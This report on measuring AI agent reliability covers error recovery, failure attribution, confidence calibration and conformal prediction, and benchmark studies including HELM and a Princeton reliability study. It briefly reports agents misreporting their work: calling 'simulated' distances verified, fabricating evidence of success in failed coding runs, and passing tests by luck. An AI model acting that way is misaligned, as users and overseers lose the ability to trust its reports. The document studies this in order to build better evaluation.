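Agents can also recover from their errors. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and corrected it. Those roughly 433 runs are about 27% of the roughly 1,617 runs with an error. This isn't the repair rate for individual errors, because a failed run may also include several repairs, and the errors in successful runs may have been easier to fix.

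The successful and failed runs differed most in how agents responded to signs of trouble. Such signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs where signs appeared, agents responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

### Evidence that agents ignored

Wang and colleagues looked for similar evidence in their 95 failed runs, most of which were attempts to answer questions that required web searches. In the runs from the larger of their two sources, the first sign of failure appeared a median of 5.5 steps after the fault, which occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run.

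In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These 60 runs are 88% of the 68.

An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, or 31%. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. When they made a new plan, agents typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

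The study contains no successful repairs largely because of its design. For each run, the annotator recorded a fault whose consequences reached the final failure. If an agent had completely removed the resulting error, the run might have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The rate of successful repair is therefore unknown. Sampling only failed runs probably also inflates the 88%, since agents in successful runs may use such evidence more often, as Zhao and colleagues found for coding.

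The annotator also chose the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, which favors early steps. But this rule alone is unlikely to explain the 18%. About a third of the runs had a second, independent fault, so if faults were equally likely at every point in a run, the median position of the earliest one would be about 41% of the way through.

Claude annotated the runs, reading each in full and filling in a form with 38 fields. It had to cite a step or line for each event so that others can check its work, but the team hasn't yet compared its records with those of human annotators. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the runs. The agents are also older, from collections of runs that researchers published in 2025. None of the runs changed an outside system, so the study can't measure how often an error leads to an outcome such as a wrong payment.

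### What a pass or fail leaves out

Pass-or-fail scoring counts early and late errors the same. If an agent records 20 invoices and keeps a running balance, the batch fails whether a wrong amount in the first entry makes all 20 balances wrong or a wrong amount in the last entry makes only one wrong.

The score also gives minor and serious errors the same weight. A clerk may be able to correct a wrong date in a minute, while a wrong account number for a supplier paid $2,000 a month misdirects $6,000 in three months.

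An agent can also pass a test by luck. Suppose it mistakes the subtotal on each invoice for the total and enters that amount. The two amounts are equal on invoices without tax, so the agent gets full marks on a test made up of such invoices. It starts making errors when the company receives its first invoice with tax. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which many coding agents passed their tests through brittle trial and error, which the researchers called "lucky passes".

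### Failure labels and decisive steps

One way to learn more from a failed run is to label the type of failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known set of labels, MAST, for teams of agents. They derived the labels from a close study of 150 runs and provided a dataset of more than 1,600 labeled runs.

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarizes MAST, which sorts 14 types of failure into three groups. The first group covers problems in the system's design, such as a missing rule for when to stop. The second covers poor coordination, such as ignoring another agent's message. The third covers missing or incorrect checks of the results.

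The labels help count problems but don't identify their causes. Wang and colleagues gave the label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a made-up fact in 16, a garbled handover between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. A developer who wants better verification needs to know which of these faults to look for.

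Successful runs can have the same error labels as failed ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 94% and 50%. Incorrect verification is therefore a warning sign of failure for both models.

Another approach is to find the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Who&When, the collection that supplied most of the runs for Wang and colleagues, contains 184 failed runs in which people marked this step and the agent responsible for it.

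*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When in which agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking. At step 16, another agent left the tenth film, *Demon Slayer*, out of the top ten and included *Wonder Woman 1984*, which was just below it. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The decisive step is 16, because the ranking retrieved at step 12 was correct and the final answer only repeated the wrong count.

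In many cases, it is less clear where the error began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that marking decisive steps is costly, often requires expert knowledge and can be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the error in 88 Who&When runs. They chose the step marked by human annotators in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. The human label can still be right when they chose an earlier step, because a false assumption in a plan may do no harm until a later step acts on it.

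Some runs may have no single decisive step. If two independent faults each lead to failure, correcting only one isn't enough. Rafi and colleagues therefore define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right result.

Some runs end because of a technical problem that the labels don't record. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs for crashes. In 26 of the 58 runs (45%) by Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the lead agent and ended the run. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

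In 21 of those 25 runs, the human annotators blamed a different agent, usually the one that browses the web. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but a developer who relies on the label will try to improve its browsing and leave the crash unfixed. This finding comes from a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of 5,040 possible runs because they ended abnormally or never finished, mostly due to problems with the harness or other infrastructure. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how agents behave, but a user whose agent crashes still doesn't get the work done.

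### How accurate automatic tracing is

Checking hundreds of steps by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the decisive step. The simplest method is to give a language model the whole record and ask where the run went wrong. Deng and colleagues tried this with three recent models, which identified the exact step in only 15% to 18% of the Who&When runs.

The DeFA method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps and traces their sources and effects. Finally, a model judges which correction would have made the run succeed. DeFA found the exact step responsible in up to 52.7% of runs and the responsible agent in up to 72.3%. Finding the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, an agent may act many times in one run, so a method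 can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Other recent methods do about as well. A method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 50.0% for the step and 72.3% for the agent. With 184 runs, DeFA's 52.7% has a standard error of 3.7 points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

Tracing is much less accurate on long runs, where it would save the most work. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of the longest Who&When runs, which had 33 to 130 steps. Rafi and colleagues' method found it in 46.0% of the benchmark's automatically generated runs and 29.1% of the Magentic-One runs, which are generally longer.

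Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, report 44% on the shorter runs. With five different models, their method's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs ranged from 22% to 31%, and stronger models weren't clearly better. However, each of these figures has a standard error of about 6 points, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage for stronger models.

Better-defined errors are easier to find. *Who&When Pro* created 12,326 failed runs by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting a failure, so the step with the error is known. On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the exact step in up to 80.3% of cases, and simply asking a model found it in 68% to 72%. But these runs are shorter, and inserted failures may stand out more than natural ones, so this accuracy may not carry over to an agent's own mistakes.

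Catching an error during a run is harder still. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run and asked whether it was already past lock-in. The model caught 28.8% of the runs that were past lock-in when it had the task's main requirements, and 18.2% when it had only the task's name. Its warnings were usually right, but few came before lock-in.

Imperfect tracing can still help developers. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve written instructions for agents that edit spreadsheets. On 100 new tasks, the agents' accuracy was 6 to 15 points higher than when the same procedure produced their instructions without DeFA.

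### Whether only the outcome matters

A natural objection is that users care about outcomes. Someone who wants a working website doesn't mind how many wrong commands the agent typed first. Checking the final result also takes less work than studying every step, and it doesn't penalize an agent for taking an unusual route. A benchmark that failed every run containing an error would reject 71% of the successful runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues, even though those agents corrected their mistakes.

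The objection is right that counting errors is a poor substitute for checking the result, but most tests check only part of the result. The renamed account was also part of the result of the Alex Turner run. A test that checked only for the copied repository and the running server would fail that run. It would also fail a run in which the agent stopped after ten turns, having done no damage, and told the user it couldn't find Alex.

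Users also can't always see the outcome and may have only the agent's own report to go on. Agents made up evidence of success in about a quarter of the failed coding runs. A benchmark that checks the final state will correctly mark these runs as failures, but its score doesn't distinguish an agent that admits failure from one that hides it.

Some outcomes also appear only after the test ends. For the invoice company, a better test would run the agent through three simulated months without resetting its records, then compare every payment and supplier record with the correct ones. This would still test outcomes, and it would expose version B's stored account numbers without anyone reading the agent's steps.

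## Using confidence to catch errors on new inputs and in long tasks

A three-month test finds errors after the fact, but in daily use the invoice company would rather stop a wrong entry before later entries build on it. A common safeguard is to have a clerk, or the agent itself, redo any step where the agent's confidence falls below a set threshold. This only works if the agent's confidence is still higher for correct steps than for wrong ones on invoices unlike those in the test.

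### A check on each of 20 steps

Suppose the agent enters a batch of 20 invoices and keeps a running balance, so the batch is right only if every entry is. Let *p* be the accuracy per entry, *n* the number of entries, and *c* the catch rate, which is the share of wrong entries that the safeguard both flags and corrects. An entry stays wrong only if the agent gets it wrong and the safeguard misses it, so

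success rate = (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

| Accuracy per entry | No check | Catch rate 0.3 | Catch rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 49% | 82% |
| 90% | 12% | 23% | 67% |

If the company measures 95% accuracy and a catch rate of 0.8 on its regular invoices, it will expect 82% of batches to be right. Suppose accuracy falls to 90% and the catch rate to 0.3 on foreign invoices. Then only 23% of batches would be right. The lower accuracy alone would have reduced that share to 67%, and the lower catch rate alone to 49%, so the weaker confidence signal has the larger effect here. An accuracy score on the foreign invoices wouldn't measure the drop in the catch rate.

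Besides the constant accuracy and independent errors that *p*ⁿ requires, the formula assumes a constant catch rate and a safeguard that never spoils a right entry. A careful clerk may meet the last condition, but a model that rethinks its own work may not. If the safeguard turns a share *h* of the right entries into wrong ones, the accuracy per entry becomes

*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

At 95% accuracy there are 19 right entries for every wrong one, so even with a catch rate of 0.8, the safeguard does more harm than good once *h* exceeds 4.2%.

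The catch rate depends on discrimination. Version A's 100 low-confidence entries contain 41 of its 50 mistakes, so a clerk who checks all 100 and corrects the mistakes has a catch rate of 0.82, and 83% of batches come out right. With version B, checking 100 entries at random gives a catch rate of 0.1, and 40% of batches come out right. In both cases the clerk checks an average of two invoices per batch.

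### Confidence at the moment of an error

Some models give almost no signal when they go wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models solve math problems and, after each step, state their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the solutions with reference answers and marked the first wrong step in each, which produced 2,017 solutions with a known error.

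At that first error, the models' average confidence in the step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. AUROC, measured among steps at the same position, was between 0.500 and 0.561, which is close to chance. Flagging any drop of at least 10 points in confidence in the solution would have caught 8.7% of the errors by Llama 3.1 8B and no more than 1.6% of those by the other models. In the 20-invoice example, catching 8.7% of errors would raise the success rate from 36% to just 39%.

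The models did respond to doubt introduced from outside. Theron replaced a model's stated confidence at the wrong step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. The models reached the right answer more often with 10%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. But the highest correction rate was 38.5%, even with an instruction to rethink, so a perfect error detector would still have left most errors in place. Inserting the same low confidence at correct steps lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. A safeguard that makes a model rethink therefore needs a detector that rarely flags correct steps.

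These models have only 7 to 15 billion parameters, and Theron used problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Leading models gave much more informative confidence on the single questions in ConfidenceBench. The experiment is good evidence that stated confidence can be nearly useless within a task, but weak evidence about today's best agents. Where confidence is uninformative, a safeguard can check the record of the run instead, since failed runs often contain evidence that contradicts the agent's error but that the agent never used.

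### Temperature scaling on new inputs

A company can adjust confidence that is too high, but the adjustment depends on the data behind it. Temperature scaling, the remedy that Guo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, also works on a single probability *s*. If the odds are *s*/(1 − *s*), then

new odds = (old odds)^(1/*T*).

Version B's 99% confidence equals odds of 99 to 1. Setting *T* to 1.56 reduces them to 19 to 1, or 95%, which matches its accuracy on the regular invoices. Suppose version B gets only 60% of foreign invoices right. Its adjusted confidence is still 95%, 35 points too high. The correct *T* for foreign invoices would be about 11.3, and the company can't learn that value from domestic ones.

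Temperature scaling doesn't change AUROC because it preserves the order of answers. It has only turned version B into version C. It also can't move a probability from above 50% to below it, whatever the value of *T*, so it can't fully correct an agent that is confident and usually wrong.

Ovadia and colleagues studied calibration under distribution shift in 2019, and later work cites them for finding that it commonly gets worse. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same research for the claim that calibration methods applied after training, including temperature scaling, perform poorly under shift.

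*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that, without new labels, no method can guarantee calibration unless it makes assumptions about how the data changed. The same limit applies to estimating accuracy. Suppose the agent could be getting all of the foreign invoices right or only half of them, and the unlabeled invoices fit both cases equally well. A confidence of 75% is 25 points off in either case, and any other number is further off in one of them.

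They also tested model "judges" that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. In 1,176 cases, they adjusted a judge's confidence on one task and used the adjusted judge on another. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks only weakly predicted whether the adjustment would fail, with a correlation of 0.25 and a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

A few new labels helped much more. Temperature scaling fitted to 16 labeled examples of the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted to the old task. Platt scaling also has two parameters instead of one, so the new labels may not explain the whole difference.

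### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit, rather than taking the confidence numbers at face value. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies it to models that judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred and abstain when unsure.

Suppose a threshold would have accepted *N* past cases, of which *E* were wrong, and the limit on the error rate is α. The method picks the threshold that accepts the most cases while satisfying

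(*E* + 1)/*N* ≤ α.

If the invoice company wants at most 2% of the unchecked entries to be wrong, it can accept version A's 900 entries at 99% confidence, because (9 + 1)/900 is 1.1%. It can't accept all 1,000, because (50 + 1)/1,000 is 5.1%. With version B or C, no threshold meets the limit, so the clerk has to check every invoice.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Suppose each accepted error scores 1 − α, each accepted right answer −α and each rejected case 0. The rule keeps the total for the old cases at −1 or lower, and one new case adds less than 1, so the total for all the cases is below zero. Because of exchangeability, the new case's expected score equals the average over all the cases, so it is also below zero. The expected error rate among accepted cases is therefore at most α, however inaccurate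 or badly calibrated the model is.

Foreign invoices aren't exchangeable with domestic ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Badshah and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch by choosing the threshold on one benchmark and using it on another, with a limit of 10%. The table gives the error rates among the accepted judgments of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model.

| Benchmark used to set the threshold | Tested on MT-Bench | Tested on RewardBench | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
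|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 10.0% | 3.5% | 9.0% |
| RewardBench | 19.3% | 9.8% | 20.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.7% | 3.8% | 9.9% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three benchmarks. The model is wrong on only 12% of its cases, so a threshold set on RewardBench could accept 98% of them and still meet the limit. The same threshold also accepted 98% of the cases on MT-Bench, where the model makes many more mistakes. Across the four models tested, thresholds set on RewardBench led to error rates of 14.9% to 20.3% on the other two benchmarks.

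A threshold set on a harder benchmark kept errors low on an easier one but also rejected good judgments. With the MT-Bench threshold, Qwen2.5-32B accepted only 67% of the RewardBench cases. The practical remedy is to set a new threshold on a fairly small number of labeled examples of the new cases. With 50 labels from the same benchmark, average error rates stayed below 10%. With 200, the share of cases the models accepted was within 6 percentage points of the share they accepted with 1,000.

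The guarantee can fail even if the invoices stay the same, because the company may change how it runs the model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight models with 12 combinations of settings. These included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and how randomly the model picks words. When the settings changed after calibration, the right answer could be missing from the model's set of likely answers much more often than expected from the original test. The size of the effect varied by model and dataset. A company that moves its agent to cheaper hardware should therefore set its threshold again.

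### Training that partly carries over

Developers can train a model to give better confidence estimates instead of adjusting them afterward. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has a model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The training compares the first estimate with how often the model got the question right over several attempts, and the second with whether that particular answer was right.

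The training used only math problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues then tested the model on new math problems, the science questions in GPQA, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model's confidence after answering.

| Test | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
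| Math | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |

Calibration improved on every test, including those on subjects not covered in training. On GPQA, the model's average confidence became more realistic, but discrimination didn't improve, so its confidence was no more useful for choosing which answers to check. On SimpleQA, the model was right 5% of the time, and its confidence was still about 30 points too high.

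A model with 30 billion parameters did better on GPQA, where its ECE fell from 0.248 to 0.025 and its AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731, but its ECE on SimpleQA was still 0.399. Training on one subject can therefore help with others, but a company can't assume that both calibration and discrimination will carry over.

### Confidence in a whole run

The company might also want one confidence score for the whole batch, so that a clerk can review doubtful batches before any payments go out. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying the agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong score, even if every step is perfectly calibrated.

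Take two steps that each succeed half the time, with a stated confidence of 50%. The product is 25%. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance that both are right is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is 0%. For any two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both right) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

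If two invoice entries each have a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that both are correct is 90.25% when they are independent and 95% when they always succeed or fail together. With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to determine the chance that all the steps are correct.

The exact chance that every step is right is the product of each step's chance of being right given that all earlier ones were. These chances are hard to measure for later steps because few runs reach them without an error. For example, with independent errors and 95% accuracy per entry, only 38% of batches reach the twentieth entry without an error.

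Small errors in confidence grow when multiplied across steps. Version B's 99% confidence is only 4 points too high for each entry, but multiplying it over 20 entries gives 82%, while the true success rate is 36%. Positive correlation between steps can't cause this overestimate, because it makes the product too low. Lin and colleagues therefore advise checking the calibration of the individual steps as well as the dependence between them.

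*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses three simpler summaries: the confidence of the last step, the average, and the confidence of the weakest step. Suppose version A assigns 99% confidence to 19 entries and 59% to one in the middle. If errors are independent, the batch has a 49% chance of being right. The last step's confidence is 99% and the average is 97%, so both hide the doubtful entry. The weakest step's confidence is 59%, which is closer to 49% and shows the clerk which invoice to check. However, it would still be 59% if the batch had 200 entries and the other 199 were at 99%.

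Lin and colleagues also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, measuring calibration separately at several points in the run. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the points hid overconfidence late in the runs. An agent that is 10 points underconfident at the start of a batch and 10 points overconfident at the end can look perfectly calibrated on average, even though the company has the least time to catch errors at the end.

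### Predicting success from the record of a run

A separate predictor can learn from past runs which patterns of confidence precede failure. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 features from the probabilities an agent assigned to its words. These features describe how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the run. A simple statistical model then uses them to estimate the probability that the run succeeded. The table compares a version that keeps only the most useful features with the agents' own stated confidence.

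| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, predictor | AUROC, stated | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The predictor was better on both measures, but by very different amounts. On Humanity's Last Exam, it probably learned mainly that the agent usually fails, which is enough for a low ECE but does little to identify the rare successes. Temperature scaling of the last step's confidence still left an ECE of 0.436 there, as expected, because it can't bring a confident agent's stated confidence below 50%. A language model labeled which runs had succeeded, and its labels matched those of human experts 90% to 95% of the time. The possible labeling errors make an ECE as low as 0.031 less certain.

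Zhang and colleagues also tested predictors on benchmarks they hadn't been trained on. A predictor trained on SimpleQA worked slightly better on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, than one trained on HotpotQA itself. But it was less well calibrated on GPQA, where its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a predictor trained on GPQA.

When the predictor was moved from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, to Humanity's Last Exam, its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.644 to 0.645. It ranked the runs as well as before, but its probabilities were far off. A company that always reviews the tenth of runs with the lowest confidence would lose little from the move, but one that reviews every run below 50% confidence could miss most of the failures.

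Training on a wider mix of tasks improved calibration. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, a predictor trained on seven datasets had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself. Its AUROC was worse, though, at 0.647 against 0.686. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

A predictor that reads a finished run can't prevent wrong steps in it. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a predictor that reads a coding agent's run as it unfolds and stops the run once the predictor's confidence in success or failure reaches 95%. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified, training the predictor on runs from some models and testing it on runs from others.

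The predictor failed on unfamiliar agents only in specific cases. When Cao applied the same predictor to two new agents and adjusted for their success rates, the median difference between their calibration errors was 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. But two errors persisted however Cao varied the training agents and tasks. Predictions that GPT-5 mini would succeed were 13.8 points too confident, and predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail were 11.1 points too confident.

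Those figures already include a correction based on each agent's true success rate, which a company wouldn't know in advance. Without it, the predictor's average confidence when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini was about 97%, but the agent succeeded only 78% of the time. Averaged over all ten models, predictions of success were only 1.9 points too confident, so the large gap for GPT-5 mini wasn't visible in the average.

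Cao looked for the same two errors on Terminal-Bench and couldn't confirm them. For GPT-5 mini, the predictor's confidence was never high enough to predict success. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted failure 45 times, and the 95% confidence interval for the error was −10.9 to 25.6 points. That range includes zero and the original estimate of 11.1, so the second test neither supports nor contradicts the first.

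### Measuring the catch rate

The invoice company can measure its own catch rate on foreign invoices, but this takes more labels than measuring accuracy. Suppose its clerks enter 100 foreign invoices by hand and version A gets 90 of them right. The company can then estimate accuracy from all 100 invoices, but it has to estimate the catch rate from only the 10 mistakes.

If 8 of those 10 fall below the confidence threshold and the clerk corrects them, the estimated catch rate is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.49 to 0.94. Across that interval, even if the accuracy is exactly 90%, the share of 20-invoice batches that have no errors left could be from 35% to 89%. Reducing the standard error of the catch rate to 5 percentage points would take about 64 mistakes, and at 90% accuracy the clerks would have to enter about 640 foreign invoices to find that many.

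## What tests that measure more than accuracy have found

A few public benchmarks have tried to report more than accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), or HELM, is a Stanford University study that covered 30 models and 16 core tasks, such as answering questions and summarizing news. It aimed to report seven measures for each task: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. To measure robustness, the team made small changes to each input, such as adding typos, and counted the model's worst result on any version of that input.

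More accurate models were usually more robust, but whether they were also better calibrated depended on the dataset. They were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where models choose the most likely ending to a short passage.

Stanford's later leaderboards were narrower. HELM Lite, from December 2023, ranks models by accuracy, and HELM Capabilities, from 2025, ranks them by average score on five benchmarks. Neither ranking includes calibration or robustness, probably in part for practical reasons. HELM calculated calibration from token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and measuring robustness costs more because it requires testing several versions of each input.

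### The Princeton reliability study

HELM tested models on single answers. The fullest attempt so far to measure the reliability of agents is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (how well an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety, and measures these with twelve metrics.

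The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web searches, files or code, each with one short correct answer. τ-bench simulates airline customers, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the right state. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

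Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The team then changed the conditions. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, a program made some tool calls fail, and another program renamed data fields and changed date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

### Consistency across repeated runs

If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then

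outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks.

A task run five times scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Suppose the invoice company runs its 1,000-invoice test five times and the agent averages 95%. If the same 50 invoices go wrong every time, outcome consistency is 1. If 250 invoices go wrong once each, it is

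0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.84.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first kind of agent, because a developer can look for the cause of a stable set of failures. But the company might prefer the second kind, because taking the majority answer from the five runs would correct all 250 of that agent's errors. Repeating the test would never reveal the first agent's 50 errors.

The study also compares the actions agents take and the time and money they use. Agents picked similar kinds of action from run to run, but the order varied more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the team turned off random word choice where it could, and reasoning models don't offer that setting.

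The preprint's formula mistakenly gave 0 to any task on which the five runs didn't all agree. An older dashboard page, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, appears to use that formula, so its scores show how often all five runs agreed. They agreed on only 8 of the 26 tasks for the least consistent of its 13 agents, and on 20 for the most consistent.

Consistent failure raises an agent's outcome consistency score as much as consistent success does. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, four agents share the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. Three are 68.5% to 79.2% accurate, and the fourth is 12.9% accurate.

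A more practical figure is the chance that an agent that has succeeded at a task will succeed again. If *k* of a task's five runs succeed, then *k*(*k* − 1)/20 of the possible pairs of runs are two successes. Averaging over all tasks gives

P(two runs of a task both succeed) = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency),

and dividing by accuracy gives the chance of repeating a success. The table applies this to four agents on GAIA.

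| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 12.9% | 0.84 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Most accurate | 79.2% | 0.84 | 94% |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency has improved little. Their consistency score rose by only 0.02 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but the chance of repeating a success rose by 20 percentage points. The second measure matters more to a company that needs the same job done every day.

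### Faults, formats and rewording

The study measures robustness as

robustness = accuracy with the change / accuracy without it,

with a maximum of 1. An invoice agent whose accuracy fell from 95% to 76% when clerks worded their requests differently would score 0.8. The table shows the results for the 15 agents on GAIA.

| Change | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
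| New data formats | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded tasks | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

With tool faults, GPT-5.2 scored 0.62 and the other 14 agents scored at least 0.95. Rewording lowered accuracy more than tool faults did. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77 after rewording, which means its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%.

The good results with tool faults are weaker evidence than they seem. The team set the fault rate at 20% of tool calls, but in the study's pseudocode, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls that return a fault to the agent is only

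0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%.

At that rate, only about 35% of runs with 20 tool calls would include even one visible fault.

Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the drop from rewording. The team asked GPT-4o to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, while keeping all the information. The filtering it describes removed only stray formatting and very short versions, so a paraphrase that had lost a detail could have remained. GAIA requires an exact match, so losing an instruction about the answer's format could turn a success into a failure.

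On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when tasks were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does less harm there because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run the wrong web search.

These tests provide little information about the kind of distribution shift that concerns the invoice company. Version B of the invoice agent, which looks for the total where regular suppliers print it, could pass all of them, because rewording a clerk's request doesn't move the total on the page. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a "limited slice" of the disruptions agents encounter in use.

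### Confidence after the task

Calibration has improved in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show both trends. The τ-bench figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
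|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| ECE | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Some apparent overconfidence came from errors in τ-bench itself. Almost every agent was better calibrated on the 26 checked tasks than on the full set of 50. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

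The study uses the agents' own confidence ratings because users of commercial models can rarely get any other measure of confidence. Its AUROC figures therefore apply only to these self-ratings, and a separate predictor trained on past runs might do better. The agents also give their ratings after finishing the task, so the results don't show whether confidence would fall in time to stop a wrong payment.

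### Reliability and accuracy over two years

The overall reliability score combines three of the four parts:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + (1 − Brier score)) / 3.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average because averaging could hide rare but serious harm. They find that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

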